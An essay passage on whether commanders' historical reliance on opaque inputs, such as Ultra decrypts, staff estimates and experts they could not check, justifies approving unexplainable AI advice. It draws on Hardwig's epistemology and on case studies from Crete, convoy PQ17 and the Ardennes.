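# Commanders' reliance on secret sources, instruments and staff they could not check, and whether AI is different

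## What does it mean for a commander to depend on something opaque?

A military commander is the officer who holds legal authority over a force and answers for what it does. No commander checks everything that goes into a decision. Allied generals in the Second World War planned battles around Ultra, intelligence from decrypted enemy signals. Naval officers relied on fire-control computers to calculate where to aim their guns to hit a moving target. Generals of every period have signed orders based on specialists' estimates that they could not have made themselves.

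Armed forces now use AI systems for the same work, and some of those systems give advice that nobody can explain. Some writers see nothing new in this and argue that approving such advice is acceptable because commanders have always approved actions based on things they could not check. This argument from precedent uses two terms loosely. "Could not check" covers several kinds of ignorance, and "approved" covers everything from a hard-fought decision to a signature on a briefing slide.

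Opacity is a person's inability to see how the output they rely on was produced. It is always relative to somebody, so the same weather forecast can be opaque to a general and clear to a meteorologist.

### What approving an action involves

Under *Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's basic manual on the subject, command belongs to an individual, not a group. The commander alone is responsible for what the command does or fails to do. A commander can delegate authority to subordinates, who then make decisions in the commander's name, but the commander remains accountable.

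A staff is the group of officers who gather information and make plans when one person has no time to do it all. Its intelligence section judges what the enemy has and might do, its logisticians work out fuel and ammunition needs, its personnel officers and surgeon forecast casualties, and a lawyer advises on the law of war. A staff estimate is a judgement of this kind that a specialist or section prepares for the commander to decide on.

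A commander approves a plan after a long process of elimination by the staff. Under the procedure in the U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), a handbook for staff officers, the staff drafts several rival outline plans, called courses of action. It war-games each one in turns of action, reaction and counteraction, with the intelligence officer playing the enemy. After each turn the leader of the game decides the result, most commonly with a calculator that estimates relative strength and casualties from each side's combat power. The leader uses judgement to allow for morale and weather. Along the way, the staff drops any plan that fails any one of five tests, including feasibility and acceptability. It scores the rest against criteria that the commander has approved, and recommends one. If the officers cannot agree, the chief of staff or executive officer chooses which plan to recommend, and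 the staff should tell the commander about any significant disagreement. The commander then picks a plan, changes one, or rejects them all and tells the staff to start again.

The results that reach the commander can hide a lot. In one scoring method, the staff ranks the plans on each criterion and adds up the ranks. In an invented example, plan A burns 1,000 gallons of fuel and results in 50 casualties, while plan B burns 1,001 gallons and results in 10. Plan A ranks first on fuel and second on casualties, and plan B the reverse, so both total three, and a difference of one gallon cancels out a difference of forty casualties. The U.S. Army warns staffs about this method because it can make one gallon count for as much as one casualty. Its handbook recommends showing the commander the raw figures and the definitions along with the scores.

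### Four things a commander may not know

A commander who sees only the tie does not know how the staff derived it. The derivation is one of four things, any of which a person can lack while having the other three.

The first thing a commander may not know about an output is where it came from. A report that an enemy division has moved might rest on an aerial photograph, a prisoner or a decrypted message. The source matters even when the report is true. Two reports that trace back to the same prisoner should count as one, and nobody can spot the duplication without knowing where each came from.

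Derivation is how a person or machine got from the raw material to the output. An officer reading the war-game calculator's casualty figure may know which computer produced it but not what the formula assumes about, for example, an enemy who surrenders early. An officer who knows the assumptions can notice when the current battle doesn't fit them.

A commander may also know how reliable such outputs are, meaning how often they are right. This is knowledge about a whole run of outputs and doesn't explain how any one of them arose. A gunnery officer who has watched a fire-control computer through a hundred practice shoots has a fair idea of its error, even without knowing how it works. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, treats this kind of knowledge as the most important, arguing that a combatant who knows when one of the simpler autonomous weapons will and won't function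 correctly can use it ethically and legally without knowing why it picks the targets it does. But a track record covers only the conditions in which somebody kept it. A commander in new conditions needs a reason to think the old record still applies, and that reason often comes from knowing how the system works. Wood grants such knowledge a smaller role, saying that it might help users learn the dos and don'ts faster.

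Finally, a commander may not know which alternatives were discarded before the output arrived. A general who chooses sensibly among three plans may never learn that a captain rejected a better fourth plan because of an arithmetic error. This gap is the easiest to overlook because nothing in the output marks it. It also exists in software. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) describe decision-support systems, programs that give commanders assessments or proposed plans, which can generate courses of action, evaluate them and offer a ranked set. They warn that the way a system frames the options can undermine careful judgement. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* proposes using AI to condense the mass of information on a modern battlefield. That may well be necessary, but condensing leaves information out, and the commander does not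 see what was omitted.

### Who has the explanation

How much any of these gaps matters depends on whether someone else can fill it. A withheld explanation is one that someone has but does not give to the commander. Newspaper readers are in this position when a reporter won't name a source. With delegated understanding, someone in the commander's organisation understands the output but the commander does not, as when a restaurant owner signs a tax return that only the accountant can follow. An explanation is missing when nobody can say how the output came about. For example, people recognise an old classmate in a crowd, but neither they nor anyone else can say which features they recognised.

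A single intelligence summary can contain all of these. The agent's name might be secret, only the intelligence section might understand the analysis, and the summary might have started with the agent's hunch that the enemy was about to move.

The distinction has practical consequences for a worried commander. Somebody with enough rank can demand a withheld explanation. Where understanding is delegated, the commander can send for the specialist and ask questions, or send for a second specialist. Where the explanation is missing there is nobody to send for, and the commander has to fall back on testing the outputs. The best test is an independent check, one that does not share the output's likely causes of error. (A second doctor who reads the same smudged X-ray is a poor check on the first.)

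AI researchers often speak of a "black box", which in the definition Wood adopts is a system whose inputs and outputs people know but whose internal process is hidden. Commanders' opacity is wider, since an officer who reads intelligence of concealed origin does not know the inputs either. Wood also distinguishes systems with too many interlocking parts for anyone to trace in practice from systems, such as deep neural networks, that may be hard to understand for a more fundamental reason. In both cases nobody can explain how the system produced its output, so both count as missing explanations, though more effort might make the first kind explainable.

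Even before computers, commanders relied on judgments that came without an explanation. The U.S. Army defines intuitive decision making as reaching a conclusion without expressly knowing how, and it accepts the method, particularly when time is short. It also tells commanders to have their staffs validate such decisions when time allows.

### Hardwig on believing without the reasons

In *Epistemic Dependence*, a philosopher's defence of relying on experts, Hardwig (1985) argues that it can be rational to believe something on grounds one has never seen and could not follow. He starts from things he believes without having the evidence: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding, and that relativity physics is correct, even though he struggled with freshman calculus.

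Hardwig claims that a layman has good reasons to believe a proposition if he has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. This holds even if the layman has never done the inquiry, could not do it, and could neither judge nor understand the expert's evidence. He does need good reason to think that the expert did the work. Hardwig finds it absurd to call such beliefs irrational, because people would then become less rational as their society learned more and each of them could check a smaller share of what it knew.

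B's reasons are odd, though, because they show that A knows the subject without strengthening the case for *p*. Hardwig therefore requires a chain of appeals to authority to end with someone who has the evidence. If a general hears a report from a colonel, who heard it from a major who made it up, no evidence supports the general's belief.

Such chains can be very long. Hardwig describes a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups in different places shared the analysis. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper was produced. Hardwig leaves the reader to conclude either that a person can know something "vicariously" or that the community knows it and no single member does. People in a large headquarters depend on each other's work in much the same way.

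A layman can still reasonably refuse to believe an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig thinks these suspicions matter more for laymen than for fellow experts, who can test a biased argument on its merits. Asking a second expert about the first helps, but the layman then depends on the second expert too. A layman who cannot rank disagreeing experts should suspend belief or, if that is impossible, admit to choosing on some nonrational basis. Commanders must often be in that last position, since they may have to decide on an attack before the meteorologists agree.

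Hardwig also holds that a layman cannot rationally overrule someone he acknowledges as an expert. This conflicts less than it seems to with an officer's authority to reject every plan he is offered. The U.S. Army separates what can be reduced to numbers and tables, such as movement rates and fuel consumption, from what takes judgement, and deciding how much risk to accept takes judgement. A general can therefore trust the casualty estimate completely and still reject the plan because he finds that many casualties unacceptable.

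It is harder to say whether the theory applies when an explanation is missing. Leefmann and Lesle (2018), in *Knowledge from Scientific Expert Testimony Without Epistemic Trust*, accept that many experts cannot explain their beliefs to lay people, but they hold that an expert must be a good informant for somebody, who may be another expert. A logistician whom the general cannot understand can still meet that requirement if other logisticians learn from what the logistician tells them. It is much less clear who would fill the other logisticians' role when no one can follow the reasoning. One possible answer is that the chain can end with a tester who has tried the system on many cases and found it right nine times in ten. The tester has evidence that bears on *p*, though of a different sort from that of an expert who worked *p* out. Hardwig wrote about people who conduct inquiries, and his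 condition does not settle whether a tester is enough.

### The argument from precedent

With the terms in place, the argument runs:

1. Commanders in the past approved actions on inputs that were opaque to them, and those approvals counted as real decisions.
2. The opacity of AI advice is not relevantly different.
3. So approvals of AI advice count as real decisions too.

A reasonable minimum for a "real decision" is that the commander could have refused, understood what was at stake and had some grounds for relying on the input.

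One can challenge the claim about past approvals without mentioning AI. Vego (2018), in *The Bureaucratization of the U.S. Military Decisionmaking Process*, insists that the commander alone should make the decision, and complains that American staff procedure has greatly reduced the commander's part in it. Staffs now prepare briefings for almost every step, which a fully involved commander would not need. The Army's mission analysis alone has 18 substeps, and the commander's intent comes fifteenth. Vego is criticizing bureaucracy and does not call the resulting approvals empty. But approval by a commander who was a bystander until the final briefing is a poor precedent. The U.S. Army also holds that commanders "cannot simply approve staff products produced without their input".

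Commanders were also not necessarily right to rely on what they could not check. If generals regularly trusted sources that misled them, the long history of the practice would be no reason to continue it.

Wood offers some of the best support for the claim that AI is no different. He compares sophisticated AI to animals in combat roles, and argues that people can work responsibly with an AI system if they can reliably predict its behaviour, even without a full explanation of it. One objection is that, in the past, explanations were mostly withheld from commanders or understanding was delegated to others, so someone could still have caught a mistake in the reasoning. The Army's tolerance of hunches weakens this objection slightly. Whether it is fair to ask more of a machine than of an officer is a separate dispute. Wood and colleagues also note that decision-support systems date from the 1970s,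 when they relied heavily on decision trees, while newer ones learn patterns from data. A patient staff officer could follow a decision tree branch by branch, so the claim that AI is no different might be true of only some systems.

The historical cases bear on both premises, and a case that supports one can weaken the other. If the generals who used Ultra knew a good deal about where it came from, their approvals look more like real decisions but less like approvals of something opaque, which makes them less comparable to approvals of unexplained AI advice. If the generals knew almost nothing, the comparison is closer, but their approvals start to look like acts of faith. A defender of the argument needs cases in between, where commanders knew little about how an output was produced but had good grounds for relying on it, and got those grounds from something also available to a commander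 with an AI system.

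## What did the commanders who used Ultra know about its source?

Most of the generals who acted on Ultra knew where it came from. Those who never learned its source were mainly further down the chain of command, and they received orders and summaries with the origin removed. In the popular picture, the generals did not know the source. For example, a synopsis on the bookselling site AbeBooks, for a book about the units that delivered the messages, describes the recipients as "unaware of their origins".

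### From Hut 3 to a field headquarters

Ultra was intelligence from enemy radio signals that codebreakers decrypted at Bletchley Park, north of London. Decrypted German army and air force messages went to Hut 3, which translated them and wrote reports for commanders. According to a history by an American unit that worked there, now on the website Codes and Ciphers, a watch was on duty around the clock, and its senior member, the Number 1, was responsible for the accuracy of every translation. Three to five colleagues dealt with urgent messages, and specialists in back rooms handled the rest.

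The staff on watch in Hut 3 knew they were handling decrypts. They repaired garbled text and marked their guesses. In the examples in Wikipedia's *Hut 3*, a doubtful place name went out as "slight", "fair" or "strong indications Dreux", and "Comment" preceded any remark the staff had added. A reader at a headquarters could therefore usually tell the German sender's words from Hut 3's.

Early in the war, though, many readers did not learn that there was a German sender. Hut 3 attributed what it knew to the opinions of an unnamed "source". If a document came from the German Army Group G, the report would say that "source" believed it came from there. The unit history calls the pretence infantile at times, but credits it with keeping the secret among a very few people, including Churchill.

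Brigadier Tiltman, a senior British codebreaker, described the effects of this pretence for USCIB's *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a post-war study by the American board that oversaw communications intelligence. He said that in the early days Britain passed off all its high-grade decrypts as secret agents' reports. Some officials knew the truth and used the reports properly. Others guessed it and sometimes used them carelessly. The unimaginative ones believed the story and threw the reports away as the work of scoundrels. They judged the reports by the track record of agents, although the information came from decrypts.

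Historians disagree about how long field commanders went without knowing Ultra's true source. Ralph Bennett, who had drafted signals in Hut 3, argued in a book on the Mediterranean war that for some time few if any recipients knew it, and that generals who distrusted agents paid little attention to Ultra. Harry Hinsley, another Bletchley veteran, rejected this in the London Review of Books. He wrote that the fictional agent was a stopgap for the campaigns in Norway and France in 1940, when Ultra arrived before anyone had arranged to brief its users, and that later recipients got a full explanation, with a few possible exceptions such as General Freyberg on Crete. The fiction lasted longer in London ministries, where people who knew the secret worked next to people who did not, though the Admiralty never used it.

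Tiltman dated the end of the agent story to late 1943, but he was describing officials and did not say when generals in the field learned the truth, so his date does not clearly support Bennett. The story seems to have lasted even longer in some reports, since the unit history's example mentions Army Group G, which did not exist until 1944. By then "Source" was also a nickname for Ultra, used by American officers who knew exactly what Ultra was and still wrote of protecting "Source".

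### Who was allowed to know

From 1 April 1944, written regulations required every officer cleared to receive Ultra in Europe to be "properly initiated into the nature of the source", read the regulations and sign a form. The first paragraph of these regulations, which USCIB reprinted, defined the material as information obtained by cryptographic means from the enemy's high-grade codes and ciphers, so anyone who read them knew that it came from codebreaking. The War Department's *Security Regulations for Special Intelligence* (1944) set the same procedure for the Pacific and Asia. Recipients in Europe also had written assurance that Ultra was reliable and that they could act on it. Neither set of rules required anyone to tell recipients how the codebreakers did their work.

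Few officers received Ultra. At the headquarters of an American army, a force of several corps, the recipients were the commander, the chief of staff, the heads of intelligence and operations, and any extra intelligence officers the commander had specially authorised. Corps and divisions normally did not receive it. When a new officer took over a post with access, the commander had to vouch for him personally or apply to London or Washington. An officer who left such a post lost access at once.

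Ultra reached these people through a Special Liaison Unit, a small, mostly British detachment at each headquarters that held the necessary ciphers. Frederick Winterbotham, the MI6 officer who set up the units, required the unit's officer to hand each message personally to the commander or a designated member of staff, a rule quoted in Macfilos' *Ultra secret sensationalist nonsense* (2021). An Anglo-American agreement of May 1943 also gave the officers in charge direct access to the commander-in-chief to advise on security. The agreement appears in Hilles's *The Origin and Development of 3-US*, a history of Hut 3's American section.

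American headquarters had one more person in the chain, the Ultra representative. About 28 officers served in this role in Europe. Only two were regular soldiers, and the largest group were lawyers. After the war the U.S. Army compiled their reports into a study that the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, holds as SRH-006. Before joining their commands, the representatives trained in Hut 3, where the staff taught them its conventions and how the watch worked. (British headquarters had no equivalent. Their ordinary intelligence staffs processed Ultra.)

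The liaison unit usually delivered messages to the representative four times a day, and the most urgent ones immediately. Each morning the representative briefed the recipients for 15 to 30 minutes. During the day they came to the representative's office, often a guarded tent or trailer, to read messages in detail and ask about them. If the representative could not answer a question, Hut 3 could be asked to search its back messages.

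Some commanders also saw Ultra's accuracy tested. When the Ultra representative joined the U.S. Ninth Army in France, the army's task was to capture Brest. The messages soon showed that its estimate of the German garrison, made from other sources, was 50 percent too low. A count of prisoners confirmed this within a week. According to SRH-006, Ultra "always had a receptive audience" there from then on.

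### What recipients still could not see

Like the recipients, the representatives had gaps in their knowledge. Hut 3 sometimes put a map reference into a message without marking whether it came from the German text or was an adviser's informed guess. The representative then did not know whether to accept it or check it against local geography. In another message, a British adviser wrote that a fuel depot "disposed of" a certain amount of fuel, meaning that it had the fuel on hand, and some of the Americans did not understand. SRH-006 treats both as minor faults in an organisation that caught most ambiguities itself, but nobody could have detected them by relying on Ultra's excellent general record.

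Transmission also added errors. Units serving armies used one-time pads, a slow cipher system. Bad weather did more damage to text sent this way, and operators found it harder to repair. The units sometimes held back important items while they waited for corrections.

Hut 3 also withheld some material from commanders. Under its routing rules, it did not send certain types to armies or to the tactical air commands that gave them air support. Some representatives were satisfied with this. One at a tactical air command objected that the commanding general's local decisions depended on the wider strategic picture, and that the representative could have worked more confidently with fuller information. A junior colleague at the same headquarters thought the service was more than adequate.

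Not everyone cleared for Ultra read the messages. At Field Marshal Alexander's headquarters in Italy, a visiting American found about 16 recipients, more than half of them intelligence officers. Very few of the others ever saw an original item. Instead, they heard the intelligence chief's assessment after the 9 a.m. staff meeting, once everyone without clearance had left. Alexander knew where the reports came from, could see anything he liked and had considerable experience with the material. But he relied on his intelligence staff to interpret it, much as he would have delegated a logistics estimate. One officer in the theatre warned that Ultra could mislead an inexperienced reader as often as it enlightened one.

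### What everyone else received

Some subordinate commanders did not receive Ultra. Under the European regulations, a headquarters that wanted them to act on it had to turn the information into an operational order. The order could not contain the precise time, date or place of an enemy operation, or the name of a ship that only Ultra had revealed. Anyone briefing pilots could give them only details that another source, such as air reconnaissance, might have supplied.

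Allied Force Headquarters' *Security of information derived from Field Intercept Sources* (1943), an instruction from Eisenhower's staff, gives worked examples of such disguises. It concerned lower-grade signals than Ultra. Hatch argues in *Overlooked, Forgotten, Misunderstood* that these lower-grade signals often gave combat commanders the information they needed to win battles. In one example, an intercepted message reveals that an enemy unit on Height 123 will withdraw at dusk. The troops facing it receive an order to keep close contact and to attack if the enemy shows signs of withdrawing. In another, the staff infer from intercepts that two German armoured divisions are operating together, and they tell the local commander that photographs show closer to 70 tanks than 50.

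The same instruction states that, except to the officers who evaluate intercepts, the source of a piece of information "can only be a matter of interest". This is too strong, because a local commander who already had a pilot's report of extra tanks would take the supposed photographs as separate confirmation, when he actually had one report and an inference from intercepted radio. The staff at Allied Force Headquarters were more careful when the material was Ultra. If they cited photographs or a prisoner as their source for a German move, the photographs or the prisoner had to be real. Otherwise they might write that German losses made reinforcement likely and name five divisions that could come, even though they knew which one had its orders. This did not mislead their readers about the evidence, but it left them less certain than the staff were.

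At sea, the U.S. Navy gave its anti-submarine commanders in the Atlantic estimates of U-boat positions that it attributed to radio direction finding. American submarine commanders in the Pacific also received specific information, often reworded in American slang to avoid suspicion about its source, and only one or two officers on each boat could see it. These commanders come closest to the popular picture, since they made tactical decisions either without knowing where their information came from or with a false idea of its source.

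The First French Army fought under an American army group whose intelligence estimates rested partly on Ultra, and the French could not be allowed to suspect it. For about six months they protested indignantly, because the Americans put the opposing German force at about a quarter of the French army's size and the French believed it was four times as large. Then, according to the American representative, they began to have a fair degree of confidence in the estimates. Nobody could explain the estimates to them, and they seem to have changed their minds because they saw the estimates turn out right.

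The U.S. XXIV Corps, which had access to Ultra while operating independently in the Pacific, reported that its general and his intelligence chief wanted to see and evaluate all Ultra themselves. It said it would oppose any policy that made them rely on the vaguer version in operational messages.

### How cover also tested the message

If the Germans had noticed that Allied attacks kept following their secret messages, they would have changed their ciphers. The regulations therefore forbade an attack on a specific land or sea target revealed by Ultra until there had also been air or land reconnaissance. The reconnaissance served as cover, since it was a less secret source that could explain the attack. A momentary tactical advantage did not justify an exception. The representatives reported that commanders were at times almost irresistibly tempted to break the rule, and one put up a poster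 in the Ultra room summarizing the regulations in five precepts.

Cover was meant to deceive the Germans, but it often checked the intelligence as well. Early one morning a signal reported a strong concentration of German vehicles in woods near Marburg. The representative took it to the chief of staff and the intelligence chief of a tactical air command, both of whom knew what it was. They ordered a visual reconnaissance flight over an area that included the woods. The pilot reported a huge concentration of vehicles, and the command redirected a nearby squadron of fighter-bombers. By the end of the day the airmen claimed to have destroyed more than 400 vehicles, including tanks and armoured cars.

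The pilot's observation was an independent check because what the pilot saw did not depend on the translation. If Hut 3 had misread the place name, the pilot would probably have found an empty wood and the fighter-bombers would have gone elsewhere.

In Normandy, Ultra corrected an understandable mistake. A wing of the 9th Tactical Air Command captured a German fighter pilot, who said his unit was based near a town called Essay. The wing's intelligence officer, who did not receive Ultra, had never heard of an airfield at Essay but knew of one at Lessay. He concluded that the prisoner meant Lessay and recommended bombing it immediately.

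The recommendation went to the command's headquarters, where the representative remembered an Ultra message that placed a German fighter group at landing grounds at Essay and Lonrai. Ultra had also revealed that the Germans had trenched and ploughed the field at Lessay. The headquarters advised the wing to skip Lessay and ordered photographs of the area the prisoner had described. The photographs showed airfields at Essay and Lonrai, and a third at Barville that Ultra had not mentioned. Allied aircraft attacked all three the next day.

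The prisoner and Ultra were both right, but the officer's reasoning was wrong. Someone caught the error because the officer had reported the prisoner's words along with his own conclusion. It would have been harder to correct if he had only recommended bombing Lessay.

Some cover hid the source without checking the message. In March 1945 Ultra revealed that two factories were making all the medium howitzer ammunition for the German armies in the west. The U.S. Ninth Air Force destroyed them within hours and bombed two or more similar targets nearby as cover. When Allied aircraft were attacking villages behind the front every day, staff could just add a village identified by Ultra to the list. Reconnaissance can also confirm vehicles in a wood but not an enemy's intentions. Two days after landing in southern France, the commander of the U.S. Seventh Army had to decide whether to chase the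 retreating Germans or guard against a counterattack from the Alps. He chose to pursue, partly because Ultra contained no sign of a counterattack. The strength of that inference depends on how well one knows what Ultra would normally have picked up.

These cases come from the ten instances that SRH-006 presents as typical, and Ultra proves right or useful in all ten. The reports came from officers whose job was to promote Ultra's use, so the study cannot show how often reconnaissance caught errors in it.

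### The representatives' warning

The representatives thought that trusting Ultra too much was a serious danger. One warned that a representative could easily lose touch with what other sources were producing, or come to believe that Ultra would provide everything. The same officer insisted that Ultra was no "neatly packaged replacement for tedious work with other evidence". American officers who visited the Mediterranean heard the same advice everywhere. Overconfidence in Ultra contributed to some of the Allies' worst surprises, including the German attack in the Ardennes.

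This advice was hard to follow because Ultra also shaped the other evidence. Representatives described Ultra as the "guide and the censor" of conclusions from less secret sources. They struck out items in ordinary intelligence summaries that Ultra had shown to be wrong, and filled gaps with information from Ultra, which they presented as speculation. For instance, the staff who studied lower-grade German radio traffic noticed that whenever German jets flew, conventional fighters were also flying well behind the front. Ultra showed that the fighters were protecting the jets' airfields during take-off and landing. The radio staff then published this as their own guess.

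This made the ordinary summaries more accurate but less useful as a check. A corps intelligence officer who found that a radio estimate agreed with an order from army headquarters might reasonably count them as two sources, even though both came from the same decrypt. Only recipients of Ultra could know how much of such agreement came from independent sources.

Contrary to the popular picture, the generals who decided how to use Ultra knew its source, at least after the first years of the war, though the people to whom they gave orders mostly did not. An army commander in 1944 knew that a report came from a decrypted German message, could question someone who had trained where it was translated, and often had a pilot's report to compare it with. He did not know how the codebreakers had broken the cipher, but other people did, and the explanation was deliberately kept from him. These facts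 made his approval a real decision, and they also make it a weak precedent for approving advice that nobody can explain. The submarine captains and the French are better precedents for acting on opaque information, but even they depended on a superior headquarters where somebody knew the source and had judged the information good enough to pass on.

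## When did reliance on concealed intelligence go wrong?

Five well-documented cases show how reliance on secret intelligence could fail. On Crete in 1941, a general may have misread a message. In the Ardennes in 1944, Allied staffs were too reassured by what Ultra did not contain. That same year, German headquarters trusted an agent who was working for the British. In the other two cases, the right experts had too little say. In 1942 an admiral overruled an analyst without hearing his reasons, and in 2002 British intelligence officers kept a report from the specialists best able to judge it. In every case except the German one, somebody on the decision-maker's own side knew something that might have exposed the mistake.

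### Crete, 1941: a message with two possible readings

Major-General Bernard Freyberg took command of the Allied troops on Crete on 30 April 1941. Germany planned to capture the island from the air, and decrypts gave Freyberg much of the plan. *Intelligence Lessons Learned From the Battle for Crete May 1941* (Perlberg, 1992) describes the reports he received. According to a report of 6 May, the Germans would be ready by 17 May. Parachutists would seize the airfields at Maleme, Retimo and Heraklion, aircraft would land more troops, and heavier units, including three mountain regiments, would follow by sea. On 19 May another report correctly predicted that the attack would come the next day.

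The German parachutists suffered heavy losses on the first day. But that night the commander of the New Zealand battalion at Maleme withdrew from the hill above the airfield because he wrongly believed that the Germans had overrun two of his companies. German transport aircraft landed at the airfield the next day, and the Allies never recovered it. Within a week they had decided to evacuate Crete.

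Two British historians, Antony Beevor and Callum MacDonald, blame Freyberg's handling of Ultra. According to NZHistory's *The Controversies*, they argue that he misread a signal on 21 May, expected an imminent landing from the sea, and so fatally delayed a two-battalion counter-attack on Maleme. Perlberg similarly criticises his preparations. Nobody had ever captured an island except by sea, and Freyberg kept much of his force near Maleme on the coast. Stubbs calculates in *Indefensible?* that only 620 of the 7,702 New Zealanders in that sector were defending the airfield itself.

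The Germans intended their seaborne force mainly as a back-up, and each of its flotillas was to carry a single infantry battalion. The messages sent to Freyberg suggested a larger seaborne attack. One of 13 May gave figures of 12,000 attackers arriving by parachute and 10,000 by ship, and a New Zealand writer, James Bliss, has defended Freyberg's dispositions on that ground. Perlberg notes that a report of about that date broke the usual practice of separating the German text from British comment, so a reader could not tell whether its figures were the enemy's plan or a projection by British analysts. The people who drafted it presumably knew, but Freyberg had no way of asking them. He also had no trained intelligence officer and was under orders not to discuss Ultra with his staff.

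*The truth about Crete* (1991), a letter to The Spectator by Freyberg's son, offers a rival reading in which Freyberg understood the messages but was forbidden to act on them. In the son's account, General Wavell, the commander-in-chief in Cairo, told Freyberg about Ultra on 30 April and ordered him to take no action based on it alone. Freyberg warned Wavell on 12 May that Crete could not be held unless the rule changed, because most of the troops were still along the beaches. Wavell replied that London would rather lose Crete than have the Ultra secret exposed.

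Freyberg's son had a letter dated 8 May in which Wavell confirmed the briefing and forbade Freyberg to name the source to anyone else on Crete. Much of the rest of the son's account seems to depend on what his father told him shortly before dying in 1963. Perlberg also reports that Freyberg could not use Ultra tactically without confirmation from another source, an early form of the cover rule. But Stubbs shows that Freyberg drew heavily on Ultra in his orders of 3 May, in which he told the commander at Maleme to strengthen the airfield's defences. On 16 May, four days after the supposed warning, Freyberg told Wavell that he trusted Crete would be held with the navy's help.

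The orders of 3 May do not quite refute the son's claim, since any competent soldier would have expected parachutists to go for the airfields, and Freyberg could have defended them without Ultra. But that also weakens the son's case, because the Germans would hardly have concluded that someone was reading their signals if Freyberg had moved another battalion to an obvious target. A strict prohibition may well have existed, but it is harder to believe that it left Freyberg no room to do more at Maleme.

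Historians disagree about whether Freyberg knew what Ultra was. Beevor wrote that he had heard only the cover story about an agent in Athens. Richter (2013), in *Operation Mercury, the Invasion of Crete*, accepts this and infers that Freyberg did not fully trust the reports. Stubbs agrees with Freyberg's son that Wavell told Freyberg the truth. Perlberg thinks that Freyberg was badly placed either way, because even if he knew that the reports were decrypts, he would not have known who used that radio network or how far the Germans trusted their cipher.

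Ultra may matter less to the defeat than this argument suggests. In his NZHistory account, Ian McGibbon calls the Ultra explanation for the failed counter-attack "too simplistic". Even an earlier attack might have failed, because it involved only two battalions and the Germans had already flown in fresh troops. Richter blames German control of the air, the Allied habit of waiting for orders, and the decision to leave the ground west of Maleme unoccupied, which allowed some German troops to land there without loss. Freyberg also had so few radios that he could not follow the battle. Even if he had interpreted every decrypt correctly, he would not have learned from them that the battalion at Maleme was about to withdraw.

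### Convoy PQ17, 1942: an inference overruled

Convoy PQ17 left Iceland for northern Russia on 27 June 1942, carrying war supplies. Commander Broome's close escort sailed with it, and Rear Admiral Hamilton's cruisers covered it from nearby. The greatest surface threat was the German battleship *Tirpitz*, in Norway. *The Destruction of Convoy PQ17* (Vego, 2016) reconstructs the decision to break up the convoy.

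Admiral Sir Dudley Pound, the professional head of the Royal Navy, was responsible for the decision. Pound knew the source of his intelligence and went to look at the decrypts himself on the evening of 4 July. They showed that *Tirpitz* had reached Altafjord, in the far north, that morning, and that her destroyers had orders to refuel. They did not directly show whether she had left again.

Commander Norman Denning, the Admiralty's intelligence analyst, believed that *Tirpitz* was still there. The shore command had sent her signals when she sailed against an earlier convoy in March, and there were none now. The Germans had not warned their U-boats to keep clear of the convoy, as they would have if their own ships were coming. Their radio traffic had been ordinary since noon, and British and Russian submarines off the coast had seen nothing. The Germans also wrongly believed that Hamilton's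 force included a battleship, which Denning thought would make them more cautious.

Denning did not get to explain this, because Pound asked short factual questions and wanted short answers. When Pound asked, "Can you assure me that Tirpitz is still at anchor in Altafjord?", Denning answered no, since he would have positive information only after the ship left. He could say that she would not sail in the next few hours. Earlier that evening, Denning had tried to add his conclusion to a signal for Admiral Tovey, who commanded the Home Fleet, but the sentence was removed after a discussion with Pound. Denning's superior later went back to Pound to argue the staff's case but did not persuade him.

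Pound's question was a poor test of Denning's judgement, because no analyst could have answered yes. A more useful question would have been how likely it was that *Tirpitz* had sailed, and how soon the centre would know if she had.

Denning had told Pound that the centre would know within four to six hours if the Tirpitz sailed. The Admiralty reckoned that German ships could reach the convoy in at most ten hours. If Pound had waited for a positive sign and it had taken six hours to arrive, the convoy would have had about four hours' warning, in which an eight-knot ship could travel 32 nautical miles. His staff thought that a slow convoy needed much longer than that to spread out, and they expected an attack at any time after 2 a.m. This is a serious argument for acting early, though it assumes that scattering would make the ships safer.

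Pound sent three signals that evening. At 9:11 he ordered the cruisers to withdraw westward at high speed. At 9:23 he told the convoy to disperse because of the threat from surface ships, and at 9:36 he told it to scatter. The last signal was only a technical correction. Ships that disperse break formation but may stay near each other for some hours, while ships that scatter leave on different bearings. Hamilton and Broome could not know that it was a correction. They saw three orders in quick succession, the third marked more urgent than the second, and concluded that *Tirpitz* was about to appear. Broome took his destroyers to join the cruisers for the expected battle.

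The men at sea had taken the urgency of the signals as evidence that the Admiralty knew something they did not. According to Vego, Hamilton would have stayed to cover the convoy until it had spread out if he had known that the Admiralty had no more information about the German ships than he had. The Admiralty could have explained the grounds for the order by adding one sentence, much like the one Denning had already written.

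*Tirpitz* was in harbour. The Germans ordered it to sail at 11:37 the next morning, more than thirteen hours after the convoy had scattered, and soon called the operation off. Aircraft and U-boats sank the merchant ships one by one.

Vego gives the losses as 22 of 36 merchant ships and one of three rescue ships. Elsewhere, he writes that 20 ships were lost after the order and only 12 reached Russia. These figures are probably consistent, because three ships sank before the order and two of the original 36 dropped out early. Other histories often give 24 ships lost, partly because they count the auxiliary vessels differently.

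Tovey called the order premature and disastrous. He thought the Admiralty should give commanders at sea information and let them decide. The Admiralty answered that this would have put an unfair responsibility on an officer of Broome's rank. Vego finds Pound's reasoning faulty even on its own assumptions, since bombers and U-boats were known to be effective against single merchant ships. Pound was wrong about where *Tirpitz* was, but his order would probably have been a mistake even if she had been coming, so better intelligence alone might not have saved the convoy.

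### The Ardennes, 1944: how much did silence mean?

Denning had drawn the right conclusion from missing signals. Two years later, Allied staffs on the western front also seem to have treated missing signals as evidence, but they were badly wrong. On 16 December 1944 the Germans attacked through the Ardennes, a forested region of Belgium and Luxembourg, and surprised the thinly spread American troops there. The Americans suffered about 70,000 casualties in the battle.

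The historian Pogue, in *The Ardennes Campaign*, blames undue reliance on intercepted messages for the Allies' failure to foresee the German attack. After the war he had an assistant collect the intelligence reports of every headquarters from 1 September to the day of the attack. Prisoners, patrols, spies and air reconnaissance had given a good picture of the build-up, but staffs had explained it away. They interpreted German divisions arriving in the area as replacements on a quiet front, strict orders to save petrol as a sign that it was running out, and a new panzer army as a reserve against the next Allied attack. Pogue thinks they did so because they assumed that Ultra intercepts would have contained a warning if a real attack were coming.

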